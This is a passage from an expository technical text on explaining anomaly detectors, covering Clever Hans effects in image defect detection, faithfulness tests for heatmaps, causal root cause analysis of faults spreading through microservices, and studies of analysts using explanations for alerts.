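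Integrated gradients (IG) would need one of these as its baseline. The morning scores 0.7, so IG with that baseline would assign the rise of 1.3 points to the reading and nothing to the setpoint. Deep Taylor decomposition instead divides the score itself and takes its comparison points from the detector. It also needs only one backward pass, while IG needs many gradient evaluations. But it requires a suitable rule for every type of layer, and its result, unlike IG's, can depend on the arrangement of the layers.

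Sipple and Youssef require an explanation to compare the alarm with a normal observation. Deep Taylor decomposition has no explicit normal observation, but for a one-class support vector machine, its last step is IG along the straight line between each support vector and the observation. It therefore compares the alarm with many normal examples and gives the most weight to the closest ones.

The objection is still partly valid, because a technician doesn't get a single set of expected readings. Averaging the thermostat's two comparison points would give 19 °C for both values, a state the building is never in.

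### Wood grain, a bottle and a zipper

Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues extended the method to three common kinds of detector in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020). A kernel density estimator scores an image by its distance from the training images. An autoencoder scores it by how poorly it reconstructs the image. A deep one-class model uses a neural network to convert the image into features and scores their distance from the centre of those of normal images.

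They trained the detectors on MVTec, a set of photographs of 15 types of products and materials in which people had outlined the defects. They also used handwritten digits with 15 kinds of corruption. The table shows three of the MVTec cases. Detection is the area under the ROC curve. Overlap is the cosine similarity between the heatmap and the outlined defect, calculated from other figures in the paper. Both are percentages averaged over the category, but each description comes from a single photograph.

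| Detector | Real defect | What the heatmap highlighted | Detection | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density estimator | Small holes in wood | The grain | 94.7 | 32.1 |
| Autoencoder | Large contamination in the centre of a bottle | Fine details on the outer part | 95.0 | 25.9 |
| Deep one-class model | An opening in a zipper | The edge between fabric and background | 92.4 | 17.5 |

The paper subtracts overlap from detection to get a "Clever Hans score", which is 62.6, 69.1 and 74.9 for these cases. This is a rough measure. If a detector never makes a mistake and its heatmap evenly covers a quarter of the defect and nothing else, the overlap is 50% and the score is 50, although all the evidence is genuine.

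Kauffmann and colleagues trace the problem to the structure of the detectors, whereas in classifiers the usual cause is a misleading correlation in the data. In images with many pixels, the distances to different training images become nearly equal, so the soft minimum behaves like an average. The kernel density estimator's score is then approximately

$$s(x) \approx \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2 + \text{constant}$$

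where $\bar{x}$ is the average training image. The grain of individual planks largely disappears from the average, so every real plank differs from it along its grain. More photographs of normal planks would not change this.

The autoencoder could reconstruct the contamination more easily than some of the normal patterns near the bottle's edge. The deep one-class model used a network trained to recognise objects, and such a network can compress the differences that make an item defective.

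The heatmaps are weaker evidence than they look, because they divide the whole score, including the part that normal products also have. Suppose the grain contributes 100 points to every plank's score, a hole adds 20, and the threshold is 110. The heatmap of a plank with a hole would then attribute 83% of the score to the grain, even though the hole triggered the alarm.

IG from a normal plank would make this clear. If both planks had equally strong grain, the grain's attributions under the approximate score above would sum to zero, and the hole would get the 20 points. This would explain why this plank raised an alarm and a normal one did not. But it would hide the detector's dependence on the grain, which matters if the grain's appearance in the photographs later changes.

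Kauffmann and colleagues also averaged the three detectors' standardised scores. The deep one-class model alone detected defects better than this average, but the average did best when they considered detection and the Clever Hans score together. The average's heatmaps were still far from the outlined defects.

### Better photographs and more missed defects

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, tested what happens when the irrelevant evidence changes. Their main detector, D2Neighbors, scores an image by the soft minimum of its squared distances to the training images. They kept the five MVTec categories in which it worked well: bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood.

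They added a step that converts the image into frequencies and back, to see which level of detail the detector responded to. The two conversions cancel out, so the score stays the same, but the attribution can now divide it among frequencies as well as pixels. Low frequencies describe broad shapes and high ones describe fine detail. The real defects appeared mostly in the middle range, while the high frequencies contained specks on pills, printed text on capsules, wood grain and toothbrush bristles.

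The researchers then changed the software that shrinks each photograph before the detector receives it. The original method kept some pixels and discarded the rest, which left fine noise in the image. The new method smoothed the transitions between pixels. This improved the image quality, but the share of defective items that D2Neighbors missed rose from 4% to 26%.

The remedy was to blur every image slightly, in training and in use. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of defects found. The first three rows are versions of D2Neighbors that raise pixel differences to different powers. PatchCore is a more sophisticated detector that compares small patches of an image with stored normal patches.

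| Detector | Old resizing | New resizing | Blur, old resizing | Blur, new resizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute differences | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Squared differences | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Fourth powers | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Higher powers help because they give more weight to a few large differences than to many small ones. Suppose a defect changes one pixel by 10 units and noise changes 100 pixels by 1 unit each. With absolute differences, the defect adds 10 points to the score and the noise adds 100. With fourth powers, the defect adds 10,000 and the noise still adds 100.

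The plank example shows how better images can lead to missed defects. If smoothing lowers the grain's contribution from 100 points to 70, the plank with a hole scores 90 and passes inspection at the old threshold of 110. Normal planks now score 70, so a new threshold of 80 would catch the hole again. Kauffmann and colleagues report that the new resizing lowered the scores of all images, but they don't report how much of the lost accuracy a new threshold would restore.

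The blur also suited this test because blurring and the new resizing both remove fine detail. The blur might not help if the lighting or camera position changed.

Some of the loss involved relevant evidence. PatchCore's largest drop was on toothbrushes, from 0.89 to 0.64. Kauffmann and colleagues suggest that the blur weakened the thin bent bristles, which were the actual defects. But PatchCore reached 0.98 on toothbrushes with both the blur and the new resizing, so the blur did not erase the evidence it needed.

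### Deleting what the heatmap highlights

Anyone using a heatmap to criticise a detector first needs to know whether the heatmap is faithful. A common test deletes the features with the highest attributions first, usually by replacing their values, and records how quickly the detector's score falls.

For an anomaly detector, the replacement can itself be an anomaly, like the average-coloured patch over the bent wire, and a heatmap that correctly highlighted the wire would then fail the test. Even a realistic replacement can cause this problem. When Tritscher and colleagues copied part of the most similar normal photograph into the mesh, the wires no longer lined up at the edges of the copied area.

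In their 2018 paper, Kauffmann and colleagues removed pixels from the distance calculation instead of replacing their values. Once all pixels are removed, the input no longer differs from any support vector and must count as normal. On small colour photographs, removing pixels in the order ranked by deep Taylor decomposition lowered the anomaly score faster than ranking them by plain gradients, an edge filter or squared differences from the nearest support vector, or removing them in random order.

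This test favours their method, however, because it removes the same squared differences that the method uses to rank pixels. With a single support vector, that ranking is necessarily the best possible. The test also applies only to detectors whose scores depend on distances of this kind.

### Listening to a wood planer

For an autoencoder, the reconstruction is a natural replacement, because the network has learned to produce normal data. Elrashid, Deschênes and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection*, used it to test explanations for a wood-planing machine. The data are 7,562 ten-second recordings, about 21 hours in total. The faults include boards that break, get stuck or vary in thickness. The software turns each recording into a spectrogram, an image of the sound's energy over time and frequency.

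They compared an ordinary autoencoder with a masked one. During training, the masked autoencoder receives a spectrogram with 30% of its area hidden and learns to fill in the gaps from the surrounding sound. It cannot copy the hidden parts, which should encourage it to learn what normal planing sounds like. After training, it receives the whole spectrogram.

The ordinary autoencoder detected anomalies slightly better, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.916 against 0.902. Over five training runs, the averages were 0.885 and 0.864, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. The 0.902 may also be too high, because it is the best result from ten combinations of mask settings, the worst of which scored 0.569, and the researchers appear to have chosen among them using the test recordings.

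The study compared six attribution methods: error maps (the raw reconstruction errors), saliency maps, SmoothGrad, IG, GradSHAP (which is close to expected gradients), and Grad-CAM (which highlights coarse regions using one of the network's inner layers). Experts listened to 46 anomalous recordings and marked the seconds in which they could hear the fault. An attribution succeeded if its peaks fell in those seconds.

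The masked autoencoder did better than the ordinary one with every method. Its best F-score was 0.63, from the saliency map, while the ordinary autoencoder's best was 0.55, from the error map. For comparison, marking every second as anomalous would score 0.57 if the experts had marked 40% of the seconds. The paper does not report that percentage, so it is hard to tell how good 0.63 is. It also selects the best cutoff for each method on the same 46 recordings used for scoring.

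For the faithfulness test, the software replaces the highlighted parts of the spectrogram with their reconstructions and runs the autoencoder again. If $E_1$ is the original reconstruction error and $E_2$ the new one, the faithfulness score is

$$\mathrm{FF} = \max\left(1 - \frac{E_2}{E_1},\; 0\right)$$

A fall in the error from 10 to 6 gives 0.4. The masked autoencoder's explanations scored higher than the ordinary autoencoder's for all methods and cutoffs, and its error map did best when only the highest peaks counted. IG and GradSHAP were more faithful than saliency maps and SmoothGrad but less precise about when the fault occurred. Grad-CAM did worst overall. The paper plots these results as curves without printing the values.

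The error map has a built-in advantage in this test. If replacing a few moments of sound does not change the reconstruction, the faithfulness score is the share of the total error that those moments contained. The error map selects the moments with the largest errors, so no other selection of the same size could score higher. In practice the reconstruction changes somewhat, but the test still favors methods that resemble the error map. It also gives higher scores to detectors whose errors are concentrated in a few moments, which may partly explain why the masked autoencoder did better.

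The formula also hides the main weakness of deletion tests, which is that a replacement can create a new anomaly. If the error rises from 10 to 15, the calculation gives −0.5, but the formula turns this into zero, the same score as a replacement that has no effect. Reporting the negative values would show how often replacements raised the error.

One version of the test replaces only the highlighted seconds that overlap with the experts' marks. If the autoencoder had responded to background noise elsewhere in the recording, this version would leave that noise in place. It therefore cannot detect the Clever Hans effect, although the version that replaces individual moments regardless of the marks can.

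### Matching the defect and matching the detector

An experiment in the 2018 paper shows that a faithful heatmap can look like a mistake. The normal images had a handwritten digit of one class, such as zero, on the left and nothing on the right. The hardest anomalies had a wrong digit on the left and another digit on the right. Deep Taylor decomposition highlighted both sides. The heatmap for the comparison detector, a Gaussian model that treats each pixel separately, highlighted little on the left side.

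The Gaussian model's heatmap is faithful to the detector, although Kauffmann and colleagues call the explanation incorrect. The model's score is a constant plus one term per pixel, and the heatmap shows exactly those pixel terms. The detector hardly responds to the wrong digit because it tolerates differences on the left, where pixels varied during training, more than on the right, which was always blank.

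The paper attributes the problem to the model's score, which weights some directions more than others, and proposes a definition of outlier scores that excludes it. That definition would also exclude the squared Mahalanobis distance, which detects when two thermometers give conflicting readings because it weights directions unequally.

A heatmap can also match the defect without clearly explaining why the detector responded. Tritscher and colleagues measured how well IG ranked the defective pixels in the wire mesh above the others. The area under the ROC curve was 64% with the average training image as the baseline, 71% with the most similar normal photograph, and 96% with a baseline found by minimising the anomaly score. As in their test of Shapley values, however, the minimisation left the bent wire in the image, so they consider the meaning of such explanations unclear.

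They found a similar conflict when they passed scores back through an autoencoder trained on the accounting data. The standard rule reached 65%. A modified rule reached 88%, but its attributions no longer added up to the score. They say the standard rule holds the input constant when comparing it with the reconstruction. The 2020 Clever Hans paper appears to hold the reconstruction constant instead. Its autoencoder heatmaps would then be ordinary maps of squared errors, so the 65% may not apply to them.

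An engineer who suspects that a detector responds to wood grain can test this without images of outlined defects. She can take photographs of planks without defects, strengthen or soften the grain, and record how the anomaly score changes. Any alarm would be false, and the size of the change in score would show how much the detector depends on the grain.

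## Faults that spread through a system

An attribution can describe the detector accurately and still lead an engineer to the wrong machine, because a fault in one component disturbs the components that depend on it. In the water plants, a forged level reading soon made pumps and tanks look abnormal too. Faults also spread among microservices, the small programs that call one another to run a website, and *STAR* (2026) reports that symptoms often appear far from the fault's origin.

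### Three services in a chain

Suppose a database answers an application, which answers a web server. An engineer records how much slower than usual each one responds, in milliseconds. Each value equals the previous service's value plus independent noise $n_i$ with mean 0 and variance 1:

$$x_1 = n_1, \qquad x_2 = x_1 + n_2, \qquad x_3 = x_2 + n_3$$

One request produces the readings (3, 3, −3). The third service responded early although it should have been waiting for the other two, perhaps because it returned an error message straight away. The noise terms are 3, 0 and −6, and the squared Mahalanobis distance is the sum of their squares:

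$$s(x) = x_1^2 + (x_2 - x_1)^2 + (x_3 - x_2)^2 = 9 + 0 + 36 = 45$$

The third service therefore failed, while the second responded correctly to its input. The readings alone suggest the opposite, because the failed service's reading is the least unusual of the three relative to its normal variance. Noise accumulates along the chain, so the normal variances are 1, 2 and 3.

| | Service 1 | Service 2 | Service 3 |
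|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the mean, in standard deviations | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| IG from the mean | 9 | 18 | 18 |
| Squared noise, correct arrows | 9 | 0 | 36 |
| Squared noise, reversed arrows | 4.5 | 37.5 | 3 |

Integrated gradients (IG) from the mean, computed with the closed form from the water tank example, assigns equal blame to the second and third services. The 36 points come from the 6 ms gap between their readings. Each reading is 3 ms from its mean, in opposite directions, so IG gives each service half the points. The formula treats the two readings alike because the covariance matrix does not record that the second was an input to the third.

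The 18 points do describe the detector, since changing the second reading to 0 and leaving the others alone would lower the score from 45 to 27. But if the engineer actually sped up the second service by 3 ms, the third would speed up too, its reading would fall to −6, and the score would rise to 54. IG measures the effect of changing a recorded value while the others stay fixed, but the engineer wants to know the effect of changing the service itself.

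Applying IG to the noise terms instead of the readings gives 9, 0 and 36, so the error comes from the choice of features rather than from IG. The error also depends on the state of the first two services. If they had been at their means, the same failure would have produced (0, 0, −6), and IG on the readings would have correctly assigned all 36 points to the third service.

Computing the noise terms requires knowing which way the arrows point. Suppose the engineer wrongly believes that the third service drives the second and the second drives the first. The same Gaussian distribution can be written as a chain in that direction, in which the second value is two thirds of the third plus noise of variance 2/3. The third service's reading of −3 then predicts −2 for the second, which shows 3. This gap of 5 contributes $5^2 / (2/3) = 37.5$ points, and the blame moves to the second service, the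 only one that made no error. Both chains fit the normal data equally well, so collecting more normal readings would not reveal the mistake.

### Replacing noise with a normal draw

Budhathoki, Minorics and colleagues (2022), in *Causal structure-based root cause analysis of outliers*, developed a general method from this idea. It begins with one abnormal reading, the target, and divides the target's anomaly score among the components that affect it. The score is

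$$S(x) = -\log P\{\tau(X) \ge \tau(x)\}$$

where $\tau$ can be any existing anomaly score, such as the distance from the mean. A reading as extreme as one in a thousand normal ones scores 6.9, whatever its units, so scores from different components are comparable.

The method describes each component as a function of its parents, the components that directly affect it, and its own noise. From the observed readings the software works backwards to the noise values, which in the chain are 3, 0 and −6. It then replaces some of them with random draws from their normal distributions, keeps the rest, and runs the model forward many times to see how often the target is at least as extreme as the observed reading. Let $P_I$ be that probability when the components in the set $I$ have random noise. The contribution of component $j$, once those in $I$ are already random, is

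$$C(j \mid I) = \log \frac{P_I}{P_{I \cup \{j\}}}$$

A large contribution means that giving $j$ normal noise makes the extreme reading much rarer. Averaging these contributions over all orders gives Shapley values, which add up to the target's score.

In the chain, the target is the third service, and $\tau$ measures how early it responded. About 4.2% of its normal readings are −3 or lower, so the score is 3.2. The three services contribute −5.6, −1.6 and 10.4. With the first two noise values kept at 3 and 0, a normal draw of the third service's noise would produce a reading of −3 or lower about once in a billion requests. The first service's contribution is negative because its delay pushed the target toward a later response.

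The result is less clear if $\tau$ measures distance from the mean in either direction. The contributions are then 0.93, −0.07 and 1.62. The first service gets over a third of the total because a 3 ms delay makes an unusually late response more likely, although the actual response was early. The choice of target also matters, because the third reading would hardly raise an alarm on its own. An engineer who asked about the first service, the most abnormal one, would learn only that it was responsible for its own reading.

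An earlier paper, *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers* (Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2019), also defines a conditional score that needs no target. The score measures how unlikely a component's reading is, given the readings of its parents. The three services score 5.9, 0 and 20.0, which ranks them in the same order as their squared noise.

### What the engineer has to know

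To use the Shapley method, an engineer must have the causal graph, which shows what affects what and must not contain loops. The method also requires the mechanisms, the functions that turn inputs and noise into each value, although software can estimate these from normal data under suitable assumptions. It must also be possible to work out the noise values from the readings. This is possible when noise is simply added, but a component that reports only "on" or "off" could have reached the same state with many different noise values. Finally, the method can identify the root cause only if it is among the measured components.

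*Root Cause Explanation of Outliers under Noisy Mechanisms* (2023) objects that the method assumes the fault is not in a connection between components, and proposes one that also examines connections. If the third service began to subtract its input instead of adding it, it would show −3 with no unusual noise. Budhathoki and colleagues would reply that an improbable noise value can also mean that the usual mechanism did not hold. Their method would still compute a noise of −6 and attribute the anomaly to the third service, which is the right place to look, but it would not show that the connection had changed.

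To test the method, Budhathoki and colleagues generated 1,000 random graphs with linear mechanisms and disturbed one to five components in each trial. Their method ranked the disturbed components better than a ranking by distance from the mean. Its advantage shrank as they deleted 10%, 20% and 40% of the arrows, but it never did worse than the simpler ranking. They caution against generalising because the mechanisms were linear and the software assumed they were. Deleting arrows is also a milder error than reversing them.

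The real-world example is a river station in England just below the point where three rivers meet. The model assumes that the flow there equals the sum of the three upstream flows plus a remainder. It attributed four extreme flows in March 2019 almost entirely to the upstream stations. This result is sensible, but the model's assumption makes it nearly inevitable. The rain that presumably filled the rivers was not measured.

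### Working from the scores alone

Learning the mechanisms is difficult even with a correct graph, because the software learns them from normal data and then has to apply them to abnormal values. Orchard, Okati and colleagues (2024), in *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers with Missing Structural Knowledge*, avoid this by using only each component's own anomaly score $S(x_i)$. Their starting point is that an anomaly rarely causes a much larger one. Under conditions that usually hold at least approximately, a working mechanism turns an input with score $S(x)$ into an output with a higher score $S(y)$ with probability at most

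$$e^{-(S(y) - S(x))}$$

Suppose two components score 10 and 5. If the first drives the second, a single fault in the first explains both scores. If the second drives the first, the second must have produced a reading with a probability of 0.7%, and the mechanism between them must then have behaved in an equally improbable way. The first explanation is more plausible.

Small increases from cause to effect are still common. In an example from Janzing and colleagues, the cause is 2 standard deviations above its mean and the effect is 2.1 standard deviations above its mean, even though the effect's noise is ordinary.

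Orchard and colleagues derive two procedures from the rule. Smooth traversal needs the graph but not the mechanisms, and picks the component whose score rises most above that of its highest-scoring parent. Score ordering needs neither. It lists the components from the highest score down and stops after $k$ of them when

$$n\, d\, e^{-\Delta_k} \le \alpha$$

Here $n$ is the number of components, $d$ is the largest number of parents of any component, $\Delta_k$ is the gap between the highest score and the first score left off the list, and $\alpha$ is the accepted risk of missing the root cause. The guarantee assumes a single root cause and a graph with at most one route between any two components. A database that affects a web page through two separate services violates the second condition.

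The procedures fail on the chain even though it satisfies both conditions. The services score 5.9, 3.4 and 2.5, so smooth traversal picks the first. With an accepted risk of 10%, score ordering lists the first two services and omits the third, which is the one that failed. With a risk of 5%, it lists all three, which includes the failed service but doesn't narrow the search. The guarantee allows for such misses. Here the fault coincided with a delay in the first service that normal noise produces about once in 370 requests, and the two partly cancelled out. For the readings (0, 0, −6), the third service scores 7.5 and the others zero, so score ordering lists only the third.

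### Faults injected into microservices

In simulations with 50 components, three methods that used the true graph beat score ordering: Budhathoki and colleagues' method, smooth traversal, and plain traversal, which follows abnormal components upstream until it finds one with normal parents. Circa also uses the graph, but it did considerably worse than all of these, apparently because it assumes linear mechanisms and most of the simulated ones were nonlinear.

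The order changed on real software. PetShop is a dataset from a cloud application in which researchers deliberately caused 68 performance problems. Some slowed responses, and others made requests return errors. The graph records which service calls which, with the arrows reversed because a slow service delays its callers.

The table gives the percentage of faults for which each method ranked the true root cause first or in the top three. Orchard and colleagues report results separately for six groups of faults, which the table combines using group sizes inferred from the percentages.

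| Method | Uses the graph | First | Top three | First, ties broken at random | Top three, ties broken at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budhathoki and colleagues | Yes | 24 | 49 | – | – |
| Circa (linear mechanisms) | Yes | 38 | 79 | – | – |
| Traversal designed for PetShop | Yes | 54 | 87 | – | – |
| Plain traversal | Yes | 25 | 26 | 3 | 4 |
| Smooth traversal | Yes | 51 | 93 | 6 | 47 |
| Correlation | No | 65 | 78 | – | – |
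| Cholesky (linear mechanisms) | No | 15 | 31 | 15 | 29 |
| Score ordering | No | 93 | 100 | 9 | 13 |

A simple ranking by correlation put the root cause first more often than any method that used the graph. Budhathoki and colleagues' method never put the root cause first when the fault was in availability, the measure based on failed requests. Availability may vary too little in normal operation for software to learn a mechanism from it.

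Score ordering's 93% overstates its accuracy, because the first two columns of results count a tie for first place as a success. A score estimated from $k$ observations cannot exceed $\log k$, so every reading more extreme than anything in a short normal record gets the same maximum score. On average, between 6 and 18 components tied, depending on the traffic and the type of fault. Choosing one of them at random was right only 9% of the time.

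The tied group is still a useful shortlist. It contained 14% to 42% of all components, so a random group of the same size would have included the root cause at most 42% of the time. If an engineer can check only three components, smooth traversal is the better choice. It found the root cause in 47% of cases even with ties broken at random, so the graph helped when the scores could no longer distinguish the components.

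Orchard and colleagues also tested the methods on 125 faults in Sock-shop, another test application. The faults included overloaded processors, memory leaks and lost network packets. Score ordering did best on three of the five types of fault. Like most of the other methods, it worked from a single abnormal observation in these tests, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the methods would compare on incidents that engineers can record for several minutes.

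*Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (2026) is a broader evaluation of nine methods that infer a causal graph and 21 that look for root causes. It warns that results on synthetic data may not reflect performance on real systems. On PetShop, for example, the ranking of the methods is very different from their ranking in the simulations.

### Whether a wrong graph is better than none

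Budhathoki and colleagues argue that anyone who wants to act on an explanation needs a causal model. Two readings can rise together because a third component drives both, in which case repairing the component behind either reading would not help. The chain supports their argument, because only the direction of the causal arrows distinguishes the failed service from the healthy one beside it.

The opposing argument is that engineers rarely have the right model. Orchard, Faller and Janzing write in *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* (2026) that true causal relationships are rarely known and that inferring a graph from data is hard. Even the record of calls in PetShop is only a proxy for the causal graph. A slow database delays its callers, but a caller can also overload the database with a surge of requests, so the influence can run either way. *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in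 Unknown Cyclic Graphs* (2025) considers systems with such loops, which Budhathoki and colleagues' method excludes.

The damage from a wrong graph depends on the error. In one of Orchard and Okati's simulations, the number of missing, added or reversed arrows equalled the number of arrows in the true graph. Smooth traversal, plain traversal and Budhathoki and colleagues' method still ranked the root cause first about 60% to 70% of the time. These errors were random, however, whereas a mistaken belief about the direction of influence could reverse every arrow at once, as in the chain.

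A correct graph doesn't guarantee correct mechanisms either. *MATERO-RCA* (2026), a study of industrial faults, analyses nine errors made by its own method. Seven came from faults that spread under conditions that were rare or absent in the normal data. Correcting the true root causes in the model did not reproduce the abnormal readings further downstream, so the method added a healthy downstream component to its list of root causes. The list still included every true root cause, so an engineer could tolerate this kind of error.

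Some recent methods do not need a full causal graph. *Root Cause Analysis of Failures from Partial Causal Structures* (Ikram, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports accurate results on a production-level application with incomplete causal information. Orchard, Faller and Janzing use the anomalies to reject graphs that cannot explain how an abnormal event spread. One event may not be enough to reject a wrong graph. In the chain, the largest noise term leaves 9 points unexplained with the correct arrows and 7.5 with the reversed ones, so a single large fault explains the alarm about equally well with either set of arrows.

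When the graph is uncertain, a plain attribution can still narrow the search. IG on the chain's readings ties the second and third services for first place, so a shortlist of two includes the failed service. Ranking the services by their own abnormality puts the failed one last. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser's scores for pairs of features are more specific. The second and third services score 18 as a pair, the first and second −18, and the first and third zero, so the disagreement is between the second and third. The engineer then needs to know only the direction of the arrow between those two. If the second service feeds the third, she should start with the third.

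## Analysts deciding whether an alarm is real

Unlike an engineer tracing a fault between services, analysts who handle fraud or security alerts usually don't know whether something is wrong, because an observation can be very unusual and still harmless. *Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection* (Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an employee who copies and prints far more than usual for an innocent reason. In the experiment described in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026), participants therefore classified each alert as a real threat, a benign anomaly or a false positive.

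Siddiqui and colleagues point out that a security team can miss a threat in two ways. The detector may give the threat a low score, so that nobody looks at it, or an overloaded analyst may wrongly dismiss the alarm. Explaining the alarm can prevent only the second kind of miss.

### Revealing one feature at a time

A sequential feature explanation is an ordering of the features. The analyst sees the value of the top feature and decides whether it is enough to call the observation a true anomaly. If it isn't, the software reveals the next feature as well, and so on. An explanation is better when the analyst needs fewer features to reach a confident judgement.

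The software doesn't know what will convince a particular analyst, so it needs a model of one. Siddiqui and colleagues assume an analyst who expects normal observations to follow the detector's density $f$ and anomalies to be equally likely anywhere. Such an analyst is convinced once the revealed values are improbable enough under $f$. For an ordering $E$ whose first $i$ features are $E_i$, the number of features needed is

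$$\mathrm{SP}(x, E, \alpha) = \min\{\, i : f(x_{E_i}) < \tau_i(E, \alpha) \,\}$$

Here $f(x_{E_i})$ is the density of the revealed values alone, and the threshold $\tau_i$ is set so that a fraction $\alpha$ of the data has a lower density. If the density never falls below the threshold, the count is the total number of features. A small $\alpha$ describes an analyst who is hard to convince. Since nobody knows the right $\alpha$, the objective is the average count over a range of $\alpha$, from 1% to 10% in the experiments.

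Finding the ordering with the lowest average is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Siddiqui and colleagues propose two shortcuts. The marginal method starts with the feature whose value is least probable on its own, then repeatedly adds whichever feature makes the revealed values jointly least probable. The dropout method starts with all the features and repeatedly removes the one whose absence makes the remaining values look most normal. The explanation lists features in the order the method removes them. Both methods compare the densities of different features, and densities depend on units, so the features should share a scale.

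The chain of three services, with readings of 3, 3 and −3 ms, shows how the orderings can differ. The marginal method starts with the first service because its reading is three standard deviations from its mean, which is enough to convince even the strictest analyst. The dropout method starts with the third service, the one that actually failed, because the other two readings fit together well without it. But about 8% of normal readings from the third service are at least as extreme as −3 ms, so most analysts would need to see another feature. On average, analysts need to see 1.8 features with the dropout method and 1 with the marginal method.

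Siddiqui and colleagues later added a branch-and-bound search for the optimal ordering, which builds orderings from the first feature onwards. The search completes each partial ordering with the marginal method, and the resulting count is an upper bound on the count for the best completion. It also computes a lower bound from the thresholds that the features chosen so far already pass. If this lower bound is no better than the count for the best complete ordering found so far, the search discards the partial ordering and all its completions. Exploring 100 partial orderings gave nearly the same counts as a complete search. The marginal method also came very close to the optimum on five of the seven datasets.

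### The simulated analyst

To test the orderings, Siddiqui and colleagues built over 10,000 benchmarks from seven public datasets with 3 to 11 features. They labeled part of each dataset anomalous and the rest normal, then sampled from both parts in chosen proportions. The detector combined Gaussian mixture models.

Siddiqui and colleagues simulated the analyst with random forests, using labelled data to train one forest for every subset of features, so 11 features required 2,047 forests. Each forest used only its subset to estimate the probability that an observation was normal. The simulated analyst recognised an anomaly once this probability fell to 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, and the results are averages over these three thresholds. The tests covered the true anomalies among the 10% of observations with the highest anomaly scores.

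All the methods beat random orderings. An oracle that could consult the simulated analyst when choosing features needed close to one feature on average for most datasets. On four of the seven datasets, the marginal methods came close to the oracle and significantly outperformed dropout. In a separate test on 620,000 network connections with 45 features and about 4,000 intrusions, the marginal methods also needed about one feature on average.

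If one feature is usually enough, the benchmarks contain few anomalies like the tank reading (1.5, −1.5), so they hardly test whether a method can find abnormal combinations. This would explain why a version of the marginal method that needs less computation, and sorts features by how improbable each value is on its own, did almost as well.

Searching harder for the optimum didn't help either. On two datasets, the branch-and-bound orderings made the simulated analyst look at significantly more features than the best greedy ones. Siddiqui and colleagues suspect that the detector and the analyst differed in what they counted as anomalous, so optimising the ordering more closely for the detector made it less useful to the analyst. When they replaced the detector's density with the simulated analyst's own probabilities, the marginal method nearly matched the oracle on all but one dataset. Most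 of the wasted effort therefore came from the detector's density rather than from the greedy search.

A random forest used as a simulated analyst gives the same answer whatever order the software lists the revealed features in. A real analyst might fixate on the first feature, lose trust after a run of false alarms, or phone an employee to ask about unusual printing. The simulation therefore can't show whether a real analyst would decide faster or more accurately with feature attributions.

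The experiment also scores explanations only on true anomalies. For a false alarm, the marginal method still shows whichever features look most suspicious, and there will usually be some. If ordinary records have 45 independent Gaussian features, 88% of them will have at least one feature more than two standard deviations from its mean. An ordering that quickly convinces the analyst that real threats are threats may also convince the analyst that harmless events are. Siddiqui and colleagues leave to future work explanations that help analysts dismiss false alarms.

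### A dashboard for power-plant operators

In *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, Dix, Koltermann and colleagues consulted operators and built a dashboard for a 900-megawatt unit of the Boxberg power plant in Germany, with an autoencoder as the detector. When an operator selects an anomaly, the dashboard shows how much each signal contributed to the reconstruction error and highlights similar past anomalies. It also plots a signal's actual values against the expected ones and lists the control system's alarms from the same period.

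In September 2023, five operators saw a presentation of the dashboard during a training day and then gave individual interviews of about 15 minutes. They rated each part from 0 (not helpful at all) to 4 (absolutely helpful). All five gave the signal contributions the highest rating because these would help them decide where to send a field operator. Most also gave the top rating to the comparison of actual and expected signals. The list of related alarms would save them a manual search, and similar past cases would help most when someone had already recorded the cause. The operators were more worried about a button for rejecting alarms, since a colleague who always clicked it could train the detector to ignore real faults.

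The operators didn't use the dashboard to judge any anomalies, so the study didn't measure accuracy or time. Like the survey of plant operators about lists of attacked components, it shows what people expect to find useful.

The most popular parts of the dashboard, the contributions and the expected signal, could also mislead analysts. The contributions are raw reconstruction errors, and the expected signal is the autoencoder's reconstruction. For the tank reading (3, 0), principal component analysis gave both thermometers equal errors and an expected value of 1.5. That value is wrong for the healthy thermometer, regardless of which one failed.

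### Accuracy and time with and without explanations

Much of the controlled evidence comes from fraud detection, where the models usually learn from labelled fraud and so are not anomaly detectors in the sense used here. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), fraud analysts reviewed transactions with only the data, then with a model's score, and then with the score and an explanation. TreeInterpreter and TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP, are attribution methods for tree-based models. The times in the table are relative to those with the score alone.

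| Display | Decision time | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate transactions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 1.54 | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% |
| Score | 1.00 | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 1.31 | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 1.28 | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% |
| Score and LIME | 1.12 | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% |
| Score and random explanation | 1.10 | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% |
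| Score and irrelevant explanation | 1.21 | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% |

The score made the analysts faster and more accurate. Adding explanations slowed them down without improving their performance, and they did about as well with random explanations as with real ones. They also caught less fraud once they had explanations. But the order of the stages was fixed, so changes in the analysts' habits or in the transactions could account for part of that drop.

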